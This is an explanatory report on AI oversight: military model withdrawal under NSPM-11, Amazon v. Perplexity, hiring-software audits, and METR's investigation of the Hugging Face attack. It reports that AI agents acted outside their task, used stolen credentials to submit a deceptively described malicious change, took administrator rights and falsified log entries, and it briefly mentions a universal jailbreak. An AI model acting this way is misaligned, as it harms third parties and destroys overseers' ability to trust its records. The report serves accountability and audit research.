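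The memorandum also prohibits unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, calls these provisions lip service. An outsider would find them hard to enforce because the memorandum expressly creates no rights that anyone can assert against the government in court.

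### Withdrawing a faulty model

Suppose a supplier discovers that a model it delivered to the military four months ago often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in dusty conditions. If the model were a consumer product, the supplier could switch it off the same day. OpenAI did something similar on 25 July, when it stopped all use of a model family after the Hugging Face breach.

Under NSPM-11, the supplier must tell the government and wait. The government can then stop using the model or approve a corrected version, which must first pass its own tests. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify which official must act on a supplier's warning, or how quickly. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from technical malfunctions, but the term does not appear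 again in the published text. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may cover this.

There are good reasons to make the supplier wait. The supplier cannot see who is using the model, so it might cut off a unit that is using it to locate incoming fire. A commander may also reasonably prefer a model with a known fault to none, if told about the fault. But people could die if a contracting office holds the warning for a month, and a supplier might hesitate to insist for fear of seeming obstructive.

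One withdrawal is unlikely to count as a repeated pattern, but a cautious supplier that withdrew three models in a year would have more reason to worry. Agencies could reduce the problem by writing three duties into their contracts: the supplier reports a serious fault within a day, a named official answers within a fixed time, and the agency keeps a tested replacement ready. NSPM-11 already helps with the last of these by directing agencies to speed up the purchase of models from several suppliers. The Pentagon needed six months to remove Claude, which suggests that in early 2026 it had no replacement it could switch to quickly.

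### Amazon v. Perplexity

In commerce, a third party may try to cut off an agent that it neither supplies nor uses. For example, a shopper can give Perplexity's Comet browser permission to log into their Amazon account and order running shoes, but Amazon has not given it permission.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also said that Perplexity had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 but later resumed it, disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep its users from choosing their own AI. It said Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising on Amazon's site.

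In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred the agent from Amazon while the case continued, after finding "strong evidence" that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether an agent acting for a user may enter a platform. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges attributed the access to the user, not Perplexity, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there. They also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*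 (2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling that rejected its bid to block Perplexity, and called Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

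The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law. It did not order Amazon to admit agents, so a user's permission is not enough to guarantee access. Amazon can presumably still detect and block Comet, or close the accounts of customers who break its terms. A customer challenging that would need a different argument, such as the one about unfair terms in British consumer law.

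The reasoning also fits some agents better than others. A shopper who tells Comet to buy one pair of shoes today is clearly directing it. Someone who asked an agent six months ago to keep the house stocked with groceries is directing it much less, and a court might more readily find that the company behind the agent, rather than the user, is accessing the store.

### Limits that no court has tested

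Neither dispute required a judge to decide who should set an AI system's permissions. The California court ruled on punishment and procedure, the D.C. Circuit on whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and the Ninth Circuit on who was using a computer. A supplier's right to enforce a limit on military use also remains untested. If the Pentagon had kept Claude under the old contract and used it in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic could have sued for breach only if it had found out, and it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon would also have held the records needed to prove the breach, and they would quite possibly have been classified.

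## What audits have examined and what they found

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so only someone with access to the Pentagon's records could have checked whether it kept to the contract. Checks of this sort are an auditor's job, but people use the word "audit" for three different examinations:

- a design check, before use, of whether the system works safely and as intended;
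- a records audit, afterwards, of what the system did;
- a compliance audit, of whether the organisation that runs the system follows the rules that apply to it.

A debt program can pass a design check but fail a compliance audit, for example if the agency skipped a legal review that its own rules require.

| | Loitering munition | Debt program | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design check | Military testers, with a central Pentagon office overseeing the larger programmes | The agency itself | The provider, sometimes with outside evaluators it invites |
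| Records audit | Military investigators, after an incident | Ombudsmen and public auditors | The provider's staff, or evaluators it admits |
| Compliance audit | Congress's auditors and the Pentagon's inspector general | Public auditors and inspectors general | Card networks, for their own rules |

Taxpayers fund public auditors, who can usually demand documents. Officials may still mislead them, as they misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt. AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators and decide what to show them.

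An audit that finds problems seldom stops a system directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can only recommend changes. A federal agency must stop any high-impact use of AI that violates M-25-21, but no outside auditor can force it to.

Design checks can also be out of date by the time a product is released. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals in general, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Even a test of the final version has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to learn much from results about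 settings other than the ones tested.

### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with software to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and to publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the rate at which the software selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software recommends 60 of 200 men (30%) and 18 of 100 women (18%), the impact ratio for women is 18% divided by 30%, or 0.6.

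The employer must publish that figure but can keep using the software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, though other discrimination law may. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also does not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. A recruiter who ignores half of the software's recommendations could make the real disparity much larger or smaller than the published one.

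For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but this does not show that the other 95% broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered. If they decide it does not, they need not publish an audit, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from employers that are ignoring the law.

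The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

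The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain, and an enforcer that waits for complaints will mostly miss the employers who disclose the least. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) says the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

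The published audits may not be reliable either. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and listed data reliability among the law's problems. Their company makes software for these audits, so they know the work well but also have a commercial interest in it.

### Government lists of AI systems

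Auditors can examine only the systems they know about. In December 2023 the GAO reported that 20 of the 23 federal agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but 15 of the 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate data. In a separate report in early 2024, the GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was not AI.

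Both reviews predate M-25-21 and examined agencies' inventories of systems, so they cannot show whether agencies now do the tests and impact assessments that the memorandum requires.

Britain has a public register for algorithmic tools, which the government made mandatory for its departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on it by January 2025. The register has grown since, but the early count was a poor measure of how many tools departments were using, because a department with no records might have had nothing to declare or might not yet have filed.

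A 2026 state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The higher count is progress, but auditors would learn more by checking the city's software contracts for tools that no agency had reported.

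### What the Pentagon publishes about its weapons

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The director publishes part of that work in an annual report. For the largest programmes, the law requires the director's report before full production, but the report does not have to be favourable. The Pentagon can therefore buy a weapon that the director considers ineffective, although Congress will know about it.

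In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. The cut may not have made any weapon's testing worse, since the military services run most tests themselves and the office could concentrate on the most important ones. But autonomous weapons need more testing than older weapons do, because software updates may require new tests.

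The Pentagon does not appear ever to have published how many weapons senior officials have approved or refused in their reviews under Directive 3000.09. In 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment. Congress receives periodic reports on approvals and deployments, so some legislators may know more than the public.

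Without counts of approvals, refusals, waivers and exemptions, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has any effect. If officials had approved 30 weapons and refused none, they might be approving everything, or the services might be submitting only sound proposals. If officials had never reviewed a weapon, the services might be avoiding autonomous weapons or classifying them all as exempt. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals without naming any weapons, and an enemy would learn very little from them.

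The GAO audits whether the Pentagon follows some of its own plans, including the responsible AI plan. These audits cover policies and training across the department, so they do not show whether a particular munition stayed within its two-hour limit and permitted area.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public example of outsiders reading AI agents' own records. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

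OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators therefore audited records of what the agents did, but not the company's compliance.

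The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data and talk to researchers. At first they had two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

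The records had other faults:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make the log show one command while they ran another.
- Many transcripts lacked some of an agent's activity, partly because resets had wiped it.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it.

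The false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR thinks tampering with the message board was unlikely. It could not rule out better-hidden changes in either set of records.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

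It also could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. Deactivating the model was a sensible safety measure, but it stopped outsiders from testing how the model would have behaved in other circumstances.

METR says that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could state whether important material was missing. METR reported no important redactions beyond those described in the text.

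A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand evidence without the airline's consent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers.

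### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The first arguments were over what the evaluators could publish. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over this as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

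Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, the lowest of which needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

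METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement suggested. METR listed the kinds of evidence that were removed, but readers have to trust its reading of that evidence.

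Financial ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate raise another doubt. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and treats independence as a requirement. Yet Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which it pays for the work and which runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

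OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader check of monitoring depends on further agreement |
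| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a longer follow-on planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

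thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes mixed terms on publication. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

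thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A compliance audit would have to check, for example, whether staff follow the company's new rule on urgent pauses.

Employees may also be wary of talking to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, an employee who fears for their job is likely to say less to an assessor.

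### Which arrangements have legal force

| Arrangement | Legal force | Who chooses the auditor | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute, with civil penalties | The developer, under independence rules | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | None | The company | External auditors due by 31 December |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Anthropic | Under way |
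| Assessments at OpenAI | Agreements with the company | OpenAI | Pilots agreed in November |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the results. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing either date.

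Illinois is the only American state that requires an audit by law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor must explain each failure and recommend improvements. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the company.

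The auditor sees unredacted material, while the public gets a summary and a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. According to Carahsoft, a software reseller, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for companies of this size. The audit rules, as these summaries describe them, also don't require a developer to withdraw a model after a bad report.

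AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol on a public register and let people report auditors' misconduct. The register could help developers and agencies avoid incompetent auditors, but it would not by itself make anyone hire an auditor.

### Can auditors hold anyone to account?

Supporters of auditing argue that a company behaves better when it knows a competent outsider will read its records and publish the findings. METR's work gives this some support, since OpenAI let outsiders describe how its agents had knowingly acted outside their task. But auditors who need a company's permission for access have a reason to be lenient, even if they refuse payment, because the company can decline to invite them back.

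Companies also pay their own accountants, but American accounting firms work to common standards, and since 2002 they have answered to a regulator that Congress created after the Enron fraud. AI evaluators do not yet have common standards or such a regulator. A levy on developers, with a public body choosing who audits whom, would remove most of the evaluators' dependence on the companies they audit. It would be slow to set up, and there are few qualified evaluators to choose from.

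Missing logs do the most damage to findings that something did not happen. An auditor can prove that an agent broke into a server with one genuine transcript, but needs nearly all the transcripts to show that no agent did. Companies can help by letting auditors draw their own samples from logs that agents cannot alter.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because there can be good reasons for it. A full account of how a company trains its model could help its rivals, and a full account of a munition's weaknesses could help an enemy. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks. Those inspectors also keep most of what they see confidential, but they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

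Courts can sometimes force a company to disclose records that an evaluator can only request. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what its attorney general says were dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case continues, the state can demand internal messages, including those on Slack that OpenAI's assessors cannot read. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and may end in a settlement that keeps the records private.

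Illinois could get some of the same benefit earlier by giving a state agency the right to read the unredacted audit reports. Developers would worry about leaks, and the agency would need staff who could understand the reports. It would also need the power to suspend a model's use, since otherwise it could learn of a serious fault and have to wait for the developer to act.
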